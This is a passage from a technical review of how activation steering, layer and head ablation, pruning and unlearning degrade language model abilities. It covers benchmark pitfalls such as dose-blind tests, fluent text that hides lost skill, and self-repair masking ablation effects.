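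| LAT | main axis of the differences between paired examples | 0.241 | 0.316 | 0.471 |

A-PSR reduced relevance by about a quarter of the scale and fluency by about 3%. LoReFT reduced relevance about eleven times as much as fluency. The strongest methods thus barely changed fluency while making the answers less relevant to the instructions. On the larger model, ReFT-r1 reduced relevance by 0.910 points, nearly half the scale, and fluency by only 0.218.

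Some loss of relevance may be unavoidable, since an answer about tax returns that has to mention sailing will use some of its words on sailing. But the loss can be much smaller than it was with RePS, which lost more than four times as much relevance as the prompt did while adding nearly the same amount of the concept.

The order reverses at the bottom of the table, where PCA and LAT barely expressed the concept and damaged fluency more than relevance. A reader would notice that something was wrong with their output. At least on this small model, fluency is a fairly good indicator of damage from crude methods but a poor one for effective methods.

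The ranking of methods is somewhat uncertain because simple vectors might have done better at an earlier layer. Yang and colleagues intervened at layer 20 with every single-layer method, which is 77% of the way through the small model. Raj found that the best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through three other models, and between 63% and 70% in a fourth.

### A floor under coherence

One might try to prevent such losses by rejecting any steering strength that makes the text read badly. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used system prompts to tell the models to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. They chose the settings that produced the most honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90%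 of the coherence of a well-instructed, unsteered model. Their judge scored coherence on fluency, structure and grammar.

Although the coherence rule limited damage to the writing, adding the same vector at every token still lowered the models' scores on MMLU, on the conversation test MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions.

Herbster and colleagues then steered only where the activations looked wrong. For a direction v of length one, they computed each token's position along it, ρ = h · v, and used a classifier to find the boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. Their mirror method changes a token only if it falls on the wrong side:

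h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

With α = 1, a token 3 units below the boundary ends up 3 units above it, a token just below it hardly moves, and a token above it stays where it was. This method preserved capability best. A variant that moves every selected token to one fixed target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama toward honesty. In that case, activations from ordinary test questions lay near or below the boundary, so the variant moved tokens that had nothing to do with lying.

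Over ten turns of emotional support, uniform steering kept the model compassionate, but its coherence declined and it repeated itself more than under the selective methods. Checking only the first answer would have missed the decline.

### One clear loss and one near-zero result

In some experiments the damage was visible without a special test. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it. The tool then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts, to find features that differ between the two sets of examples, and sets several of those features to new values.

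Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading, on 171 MMLU questions. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-4o-mini graded the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and condition | MMLU accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 64.1% | 4.57 |
| Llama 8B, behaviour requested in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 |
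| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| Llama 70B, behaviour requested in the prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 |

The paper's headline figures are 66% accuracy with prompting and 46% with steering. Compared with the unsteered 8B model, steering loses 18 points, which is still more than a quarter of that model's correct answers. Some of this loss may come from formatting, because any answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

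The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. The 8B model had 60.8% accuracy when steered to be concise. When it was steered to be "educational and accessible", its accuracy was 24.7%, about the rate for guessing, and its coherence was 1.7. In general, steering towards humour or emotion lowered accuracy a lot, while steering towards behaviours that suit an exam answer lowered it only a little.

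A low coherence grade was a good reason to distrust an answer here. Answers with the lowest grade were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those with the highest. But the correlation between coherence and correctness across individual answers was only about 0.3, so a high grade did not reliably show that an answer was right.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to six models and nine behaviours. To check general ability, they ran MMLU and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, for three of the behaviours at multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5. They described performance as virtually unchanged.

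Steering with a self-awareness vector changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.5 points on Qwen 3B and 1.5 points on Qwen 32B. But accuracy fell by as much as 8.5 points on Llama 7B, from 59.6% to 51.1%, and rose by as much as 12.3 points on Qwen 7B, from 46.1% to 58.4%. The vector is unlikely to have taught Qwen 7B that much about subjects such as law and chemistry. Unsteered, Qwen 7B scored 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B, so it may have struggled with the answer format, and steering may have helped with that.

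Two of the reassuring results are weak evidence that steering does no damage. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU with and without steering, which is already below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could not reveal a loss. On TriviaQA, each of the four Qwen models had the same score to one decimal place under every behaviour and both multipliers. Even harmless steering usually changes a few answers, so the vector most likely never reached the computation that produced the answers.

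### How a test can miss the steering

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, had planned to measure capability with MMLU while adding the steering vector only at the last token position. Accuracy stayed flat at every strength they used. As a check, they added the vector at all positions, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. MMLU could detect damage, but the first set-up barely exposed the model to the steering.

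This happens because evaluators score each MMLU question in a single forward pass, without the model generating any text, so steering the last position adds the vector only once. The activations for the question and the options are unchanged, and later layers can still use them through attention.

When the model generates text, each new token becomes the last position in turn, so a 200-token solution receives the vector 200 times, unlike in the one-pass test. Each token also draws on earlier ones that steering has already altered. The same happens when a user chats with the steered model. Bhandari and Wade call the one-pass test "dose-blind" and replace it with GSM8K, where the model writes out its solutions.

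This suggests that part of the gap between the protected benchmarks and GSM8K in Raj's results may come from how much steering each test received, and not only from how hard the problems are. Raj starts steering at the beginning of the answer, which probably means a single steered position on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but means every token of the solution on GSM8K. The protected benchmarks could still detect some damage. HellaSwag scores whole endings, which gives steering more tokens to act on, and it was often the benchmark that limited steering strength in three of the models. In Llama 3.1, however, the limit usually came from MMLU, so even brief steering can matter.

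The same distinction helps explain why MMLU results differ so much across these studies. Sprejer and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, so its MMLU answers depended on text generated under continuous steering. Li, Fastowski and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where they added the vector, with one passage saying the prompt tokens and another the positions after the prompt. If they added it only after the prompt, a one-pass test could miss its effect completely, but the changes on Llama 7B and Qwen 7B show that steering had some effect on MMLU.

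Exposure can't account for everything. Sprejer and colleagues also changed several features at once, using only the default strength, and they suggest that a lower strength might have preserved more capability. To separate the effects of method and strength, one has to compare interventions that steer the model equally far.

### Comparing costs at equal effect

The same steering coefficient α can have different effects in different models. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, the steering vectors have length one, so α is the length of the added vector. At the layers they steered, the average activation has a length of about 9 in Llama 3.1 and 267 in Qwen2.5. Setting α to 5 therefore adds a vector about half as long as the average activation in Llama and about one-fiftieth as long in Qwen.

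Measuring steering strength relative to activation length removes that difference in scale, but models also differ in how much steering they tolerate. Bhandari and Wade steered four models toward longer or shorter reasoning and recorded how often the output failed to end properly or became repetitive. Qwen's output stayed nearly free of these failures up to α = 40, or 15% of its activation length. The corresponding limits were about 38% for Mistral and about 50% for Gemma. Llama's limit was about 64% when steered toward shorter answers and 85% toward longer ones.

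They therefore compare models at the same behavioural effect. For sentiment steering, a classifier scores how positive the model's text is at each strength. The target is a fixed fraction of the way from the unsteered score to the most extreme score the model reaches:

E* = baseline + f × (extreme − baseline)

Let α* be the strength at which the model reaches E*. The cost of steering is then the capability lost at that point:

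cost = cap(0) − cap(α*)

where cap is accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems. Suppose the sentiment score is 0.2 without steering and 0.8 at its peak. With f = 0.5, the target is 0.5. If GSM8K accuracy is 0.86 without steering and 0.83 at the strength that reaches the target, the cost is 0.03.

In the three models that Bhandari and Wade tested this way without compression, steering sentiment lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.05. That is much less than Raj's average loss of 10 points on the same benchmark, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Raj makes the largest change in behaviour that the multiple-choice budget allows, over seven behaviours, while Bhandari and Wade usually steer one behaviour halfway to the maximum. They also try f = 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.3, and accept the first level that lowers the uncompressed model's score by less than 0.10. Larger losses therefore can't appear in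 their average, although most runs passed at f = 0.5.

The study's main question was whether steering causes more capability loss in quantized models, which store weights at lower precision to save memory. At equal steering effect, 8-bit storage changed the loss by −0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.026 to 0.007, so any added loss is small. For 4-bit storage, the interval was too wide to tell whether the loss increases.

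Reporting only the accuracy lost to steering, without the accuracy beforehand, can make a worse model look better. Without steering, Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was 0.545, but only 0.365 with 4-bit weights. Steering then appeared to reduce the 4-bit model's accuracy less than the original's. Bhandari and Wade attribute this partly to a floor effect, since the 4-bit model had already lost 18 points and had less left to lose.

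The method also breaks down when the behaviour score counts collapse as an effect. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut the median length by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, and beyond that point the models returned nothing. The procedure recorded the median length as zero whenever every answer failed, and it could take that zero as the most extreme effect. The target then fell in the range where the model was already collapsing. The average capability loss was 0.08 where few answers near the target had failed and 0.53 where at least 30% had.

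Bhandari and Wade's fix excludes every steering strength at which more than 10% of answers fail and sets the target from the remaining strengths. Under that rule, steering uncompressed Qwen, Gemma and Mistral to reason at greater length lowered GSM8K accuracy by between 0.006 and 0.023. These figures are approximate because Bhandari and Wade had measured accuracy at strengths chosen under the old rule and had to interpolate.

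### What else the vector changes

A steering vector for one behaviour may also change others. Researchers call steering specific if it changes only the target behaviour. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities such as mathematics. Control specificity means preserving behaviours closely related to the target. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robustness specificity means preserving those related behaviours when the inputs change, for instance when a user disguises a harmful request.

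Most of the losses above fall under general specificity. To measure the effect on other behaviours, Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the remaining six, at several depths in all four models. The added vector was always a fifth as long as the average activation. At most depths the average change in probability was small, between 0.006 and 0.016. But it rose to 0.036 about 42% of the way through the network, close to the layers that Raj had chosen for steering in three of the four models. Steering may therefore affect other behaviours most at the layers where it works best.

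Testing in other languages can also expose side effects. Yang and colleagues built their interventions with English examples and then asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the method HyperSteer added about as much of the concept in these languages as in English, with a gain of 0.80 against 0.79. But its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72, and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect, 11 lost more relevance outside English. A developer who tested in English and then saw the concept appear in Korean might wrongly conclude that the intervention worked as well there as in English.

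Before any test is run, the angle between two steering vectors gives a weak hint about whether adding one will raise or lower the other's behaviour, but almost no information about the size of the change. If the vector for sycophancy points in roughly the same direction as the one for hallucination, for example, adding one should raise both. Raj checked this on 1,176 pairs of measurements, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The rank correlation between similarity and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29, which is weak but distinguishable from zero. When Raj ignored the signs and tested whether better-aligned vectors, in either direction, had larger effects, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

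Steering strength predicts general damage better than the angle does, as the correlation of 0.82 between strength and loss on Wikipedia text suggests. But direction also matters. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved MMLU accuracy on the smaller Gemma model, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a drop. If only strength mattered, both directions would have had the same effect.

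Random vectors could show how much of the capability loss depends on the steering vector's direction. Raj compared the learned vectors with random ones of the same length and with random ones that disturbed the model's output about equally, and found that only the learned vectors reliably changed the target behaviour. The comparison did not cover GSM8K, so it is still unknown whether random vectors of the same size would have lowered the score as much.

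## Ablation: what goes wrong when layers, attention heads or weights are removed

Removing layers from a language model makes it smaller and faster, and often hardly changes its scores on multiple-choice tests. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects tasks that require generating text. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each version on maths problems (GSM8K), programming problems (HumanEval+) and news article summaries (XSUM).

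Removing some layers made little difference, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing others caused sharp drops in maths and code, and the depth of these layers varied between models. Summaries were much less affected, and got worse mainly when a removal made the model's text break down in general.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether looping or babbling explained the sharp drops in scores by counting repeated runs of four words and measuring how similar the model's answers were to each other. This explanation fits some cases, such as Qwen without layer 2, where repetition rose and scores fell together. But near the sharp drops in maths and code for Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely intact. Removing layer 24 from Mistral greatly increased repetition without lowering task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling. Someone judging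 by the prose alone would therefore have missed the losses in Qwen and Llama and wrongly concluded that Mistral had lost ability too.

One of the pruned models was asked how many eggs Gary collects in a week if he buys 4 chickens, later has eight times as many, and gets 6 eggs a day from each. The model chose the right operation at every step and explained each one clearly, but it got two of the multiplications wrong. It correctly worked out that Gary has 32 chickens, then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 and that 364 × 7 = 2,448. The right answer is 1,344 eggs.

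### Testing arithmetic without any writing

A model that gets a product wrong in the middle of a solution may have lost track of the problem, miscopied a number, or become unable to multiply. To isolate the calculation, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They looked only at the first token of the answer, so a model couldn't fail by looping or by losing its place in a long solution. They recorded whether the correct digit had the highest probability and how much its log-probability had changed from that of the intact model.

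In Llama, removing layers near the middle lowered both measures substantially, and these were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt GSM8K. The removals therefore damage the calculation itself. It is harder to tell how much of the GSM8K loss comes from this damage. The calculation test requires two operations in one pass, with no chance to write down the intermediate result, and even the intact Llama got only about 60% of the problems right. A damaged model that first writes "7 + 5 = 12" might do better than the test suggests.

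Removing layer 23 from Qwen also caused a sharp increase in mismatched brackets in code. In one example from the study, a model wrote a sensible function for making a list palindromic but closed a square bracket with a round one. A person skimming the code could easily miss this error, which prevents the program from running.

### What retraining restores

Engineers usually retrain a model after pruning it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the intact models. After retraining, Llama had nearly 90% of its original accuracy on classification benchmarks, which only require comparing fixed answers, but 63.4% on tasks where it had to generate text.

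These percentages make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because guessing raises scores on the classification benchmarks but adds almost nothing on GSM8K. If the intact model scores 68% on a four-choice test and the retrained one scores 61%, the retrained model has kept 90% of the original score. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the margin over guessing has shrunk from 43 points to 36, which is 84% of the original margin. Two of the seven classification benchmarks offer only two choices. On those, a fall from 75% to 67.5% also counts as keeping 90%, but the margin over guessing shrinks by 30%. Correcting for guessing is still unlikely to close the whole gap.

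Shrestha and colleagues then made recovery easier by retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, again with solutions from the intact models. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, though it had scored only 46.1% before pruning.

Much more retraining may not be enough either. Minitron's developers removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the result on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. On the single-digit arithmetic test, the original scored 58% and the pruned model scored 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Further training on the original's answers did not restore the ability. But Minitron's developers report stronger results after additional stages that included maths and code training, so the loss need not be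 permanent, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that it is.

Long chains of reasoning seem especially fragile. According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), removing even a few layers can take away the benefit a model normally gets from reasoning longer, while its results on knowledge tasks remain stable. Small-scale retraining did little to help.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

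GSM8K differs from a multiple-choice test in both subject and format, so comparing results on the two can't separate the effects of each. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the questions the same and changed only the scoring. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested both models on MMLU. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, only the first few layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

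Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the first result in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. On multiple-choice tasks, they found a sharp transition partway through the network, where the model becomes able to pick out the correct option. Removing layers before this transition made performance collapse, while removing later ones had little effect because they only have to keep the correct option ranked first.

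The evidence is less clear on whether generating text itself requires the deep layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) tested whether these layers matter for reasoning or whenever a model has to generate many tokens. GSM8K accuracy fell with any amount of pruning, but MMLU with written reasoning held up about as well as ordinary MMLU. The MMLU result counts against the idea that long generation needs the deep layers, and seems to conflict with the result from Song and colleagues. Retraining may explain the difference, because the earlier paper retrained its models after pruning, which could have restored their ability to write answers in the expected form. Without retraining, a model could know the answer but get no credit because it writes it in the wrong form.

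Pruned models sometimes retain the knowledge needed for an answer they fail to write. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tests pruned models on questions they answered correctly before pruning, asking them both to write the answer and to select it from a list. Aggressively pruned models often failed to write the answer but still selected it. The knowledge apparently remained but was too weak to become the model's top response. Some correct selections will be lucky guesses, and smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well.

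*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites the LLM-KICK benchmark, on which some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy in answering factual questions while their perplexity remained reasonable. We can't conclude from that figure alone that 97% of the facts were gone.

### Reaching the answer and failing to stop

With reasoning models, broken output can also hide an ability that is still there. These models write a long chain of reasoning and then a marker that ends it, followed by the answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, zeroed 50% to 70% of the weights in several such models. They then looked at harder problems from the MATH-500 benchmark that the intact models had solved. The figures for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 are:

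| Weights removed | Correct | Finished but wrong | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

Almost all the additional failures were responses that hit the 16,384-token limit. At 60%, about 41% of these unfinished responses already contained the correct answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. The model then kept checking, correcting or repeating itself until it reached the limit.

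Nguyen and colleagues also gave the pruned model the intact model's solutions as input. With 60% of its weights removed, the model assigned the end marker a probability of at least 0.92 at the point where the intact model had stopped. It could identify the end of a good solution but often didn't reach that point in its own. With 70% removed, the probability fell to about 0.04, so heavier pruning damaged this ability too.

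Steering the pruned model away from continuations that looped and toward ones that ended led it to finish more answers and raised its accuracy. Because the weights hadn't changed, this is good evidence that pruning had left intact some of the ability that seemed lost.

Removing weights did destroy some of the model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues quadrupled the token limit on AIME 2025, a harder maths competition. For the 7-billion-parameter model with half its weights removed, unfinished answers fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy hardly changed, so most of the newly finished answers must have been wrong. A correct number somewhere in a long text is also weaker evidence of ability than a correct final answer, because the model may have proposed other numbers too.

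### Symptoms borrowed from aphasia

Repetition counts and accuracy scores measure only a small part of how a damaged model writes, so several groups have drawn on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to describe it more fully. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, but understand speech relatively well. Wernicke's aphasia is a closer parallel to a model whose good prose hides damage, because people with it speak fluently but say things that make little sense or have little to do with the question.

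In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In each test, they set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights to zero in one matrix from the attention heads or feed-forward block of one layer. The models answered 20 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, false starts, repetition and straying off topic.

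One prompt was to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl. With an attention matrix removed, Gemma wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. With a feed-forward matrix removed, it wrote that the girl was falling and called the scene "a moment of intense, heartbreaking loss". The scorer found no symptoms in the intact model's description, which included a small blue toy that the prompt doesn't mention.

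Feed-forward damage more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage more often produced broken fluency and malformed words. The difference is real but small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Across all 21 symptoms, the two kinds of damage differed by about as much as two neighbouring levels of severity did. A classifier tested on a model left out of its training data identified the kind of damage correctly about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

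The evidence on fluency is weaker. False starts, one of the fluency symptoms, were about one percentage point more common after feed-forward damage. The intact models also wrote badly. On prompts that called for connected text, their average rate of repetition, stock phrases and straying off topic was 32.3%, compared with 33.4% in the damaged models. Both rates were high partly because the models always chose the most probable token, which encourages loops.

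### How much the damage resembles aphasia

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim about human patients in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They fine-tuned two OLMo models on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the models' components by how much they contributed to learning each type. They then disabled up to 2% of the components in the original models, starting with the highest ranked. When asked "How are you today?", one damaged model replied "Yes" and another replied "You are not an AI model." This targeted damage lowered scores on a text version of a clinical test more than the same amount of random damage did.

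That shows that the chosen components matter for language. It is weaker evidence that the damaged models resemble patients, because the main result is a single overall score that can fall for many reasons. The clinical cut-off for aphasia is 93.8, and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage would count as aphasia. In the standard OLMo model, the results for the two types also converged as the damage increased. They stayed further apart in the other model, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks.

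Roll and colleagues compared their damaged models with 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia, and found quite different patterns. The scorer marked the meaning as unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the model outputs. The human samples also showed difficulty finding words more often (22.2% versus 0.3%) and repetition loops less often (10.9% versus 43.4%). The researchers agree that if one looks for matches, some kinds of model damage resemble one type of aphasia more than another, but they argue that the differences outweigh these matches.

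*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. It uses a classifier trained on patients' transcripts and on garbled model output, so that ordinary machine failure isn't classified as aphasia. The method ranks heads by how much removing each one alone makes the model's answer resemble the chosen type. It then removes more and more heads until the classifier gives that type a probability above 0.5, and restores any head whose removal wasn't needed. The search covered 42 settings, combining the three targets with seven models and two tasks, telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich. It succeeded in 38 of them, including 13 of the 14 for Wernicke's aphasia. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged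 models' answers.

But the search stops as soon as it finds a set of heads that works for one answer, so a high success rate is not surprising. Applying the same lesions to other prompts is a harder test. Across a larger set of 11 models, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Steering vectors made from patients' transcripts carried over much better. The sets of heads for the two types also overlapped heavily. In the typical pair, the larger set contained more than half of the heads in the smaller one.

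The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* explicitly shares Roll and colleagues' caution about matching parts of a model to brain regions, but it concludes that models break down in ways that align with clinical profiles and calls their organisation functionally analogous to the brain's. Its results support the narrower claim that one can find damage that makes a particular answer resemble a type of aphasia. That is compatible with Roll and colleagues' finding that damage in general doesn't look like aphasia.

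The damage did lower performance more generally. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the typical score fell from 8.5 to 4. On two MMLU subjects, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89 nats, enough to cut a probability of 0.60 to about 0.25. The same damage could produce the style of a particular aphasia in one answer but not in others, so the style of a single answer was a poor guide to how much the model had lost.

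### Zero is an unusual value

All these experiments infer what a component does from what happens without it. This inference is risky when the component's output is replaced with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If one number in a head's output normally lies between 3 and 5, later layers have not been trained to handle a 0 there. They may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if they could work without the information.

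Instead of zeroing a component's output, researchers can replace it with the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on some other text (resample ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both methods keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both delete information that varies from text to text but preserve what stays constant, such as generic grammar processing. The choice of method may therefore affect fluency. With mean ablation, a model could lose a fact and still write smoothly, while zeroing the same component might also disturb its grammar.

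To test whether their results depended on setting weights to zero, Roll and colleagues instead replaced weights with the average weight of the matrix, and got similar results. But that average is so close to zero that the replacement values were only about 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced, so the test barely differs from zeroing. With row or column averages, which were somewhat larger, the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage matched the zeroing result much less closely.

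### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one attention layer, another layer can compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replace the output with one from an unrelated text and compare two changes:

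self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Without compensation, removing that contribution would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found that in many models, later layers compensate when an attention head is removed. This self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. One cause is a group of feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write. When the head is removed, these neurons cancel less.

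Another cause, which may account for about 30% of the effect, involves no component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new number S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change is

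Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling hides more than a third of the loss. Zeroing is especially prone to this. On the tokens where one head contributed most, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing its output reduced S in every case, while substituting its output from another text did so in 91%.

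*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads already counteract others in the intact model. When an ablation removes one side, the opposing effect weakens too, and the net loss is smaller than expected. Some apparent repair may therefore not be a response to the damage.

Removing parts of a model one at a time can overlook backup components. Earlier research on GPT-2 small identified eight attention heads that take over when three main heads for a particular task are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked heads by how much harm removing each one did to the intact model. A backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much more each one mattered once the main heads were gone, the figure was 94%.

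Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the activations, and then delete the single direction it uses. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that this doesn't remove the information, and recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before drawing conclusions. Deleting a larger set of directions did hide the information from every linear probe in that study.

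### Larger models need heavier damage

Roll and colleagues also tried their method on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. When they zeroed a quarter of the weights in one of the feed-forward matrices across those layers, 41% of outputs contained repetition loops, compared with 2% when they did the same to an attention matrix. One possible reason the larger model tolerated more damage is that other parts compensated.

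Shrestha and colleagues used the same Qwen model and found that removing one whole layer could sharply reduce its maths and coding scores while its text stayed largely intact. Removing a whole layer takes out more than removing one or two of its matrices, but the comparison suggests that a large model can lose a great deal before its writing gets noticeably worse.

Depth may matter in a similar way. In the small models, damage more than about 70% of the way through the network caused almost no symptoms. But when Song and colleagues removed single attention heads from the last layer of Qwen3 8B, a few of the removals lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. They call these reasoning heads, but heads so close to the output might also help the model write its final answer in a form the scorer accepts.

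## Unlearning: damage to knowledge and skills that were meant to stay

A model trained on TOFU's invented authors answers questions about all of them with the same weights. Training it to forget what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living therefore changes weights that it also uses to recall what other authors' fathers did. For one small step of gradient ascent on a forget-set example F, the effect on a retained example R is approximately

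change in L_R ≈ η × (∇L_F · ∇L_R)

where L_F and L_R are the model's losses on the two examples and η is the step size. Each gradient ∇L lists how the loss depends on each weight. If both losses depend on the weights in similar ways, the product is positive, and the step that makes the model worse at F also makes it worse at R. If they depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and R hardly changes.

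Two examples can be similar in this way because they concern related facts, or simply because both are in English. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, concentrate on the shared language. Gradient ascent on "Her father is a civil engineer" also makes "is" and "a" less likely, and the model needs those words everywhere. They define the conflict between forgetting one token i and keeping the retain set as

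κ_i = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_min]

Here θ is the weights, R(θ) is the loss on the retain set, R* is the lowest possible value of that loss, ℓ_i is the forgetting loss on the token, and ℓ_min is the lowest value ℓ_i can take. The conflict is small if some setting of the weights achieves both aims. That should be possible for "civil" but not for "is". When Yüce and colleagues trained only on tokens that carried the target information, the balance between forgetting and retention improved substantially. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from suppressing ordinary words.

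### Losses close to the target

The damage is more local when retained data shares facts with the forget set. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each retained example's activations and those for the forget set. They used word overlap to compare the model's answers before and after unlearning. Answers degraded most on the examples closest to the forget set. The distances hardly changed during training (by less than 2.8% for 95% of the examples tracked), so a developer can identify the vulnerable examples in advance. When the researchers used those examples more often in retain-set training, scores on related knowledge rose by about 6 points.

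A broad test can miss such losses because few of its questions are about the affected area. Take an invented test with 1,000 questions, of which 20, or 2%, lie near the forgotten material. The model gets 16 of those 20 right before unlearning and 10 afterwards. Accuracy on them has fallen by 30 points, but accuracy on the whole test has fallen by

0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points

If unlearning also flips 40 other answers at random, with each flip equally likely to help or hurt, the 95% interval for the overall change runs from about −1.9 to +0.7 points. An evaluator who saw only the total score couldn't tell that unlearning had done any damage.

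Xu and colleagues' results on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world entities, show the same effect. They tested 15 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original in all of them, while scores on knowledge related to the target fell by between 6 and 26 points. Some examples:

| Version | Related knowledge | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 63.3 | 706.6 |
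| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 63.5 | 707.7 |
| Negative preference optimization | 72.1 | 62.8 | 693.1 |
| KARU with PPO | 67.7 | 63.5 | 717.7 |
| RULE with PPO | 61.4 | 63.3 | 641.5 |

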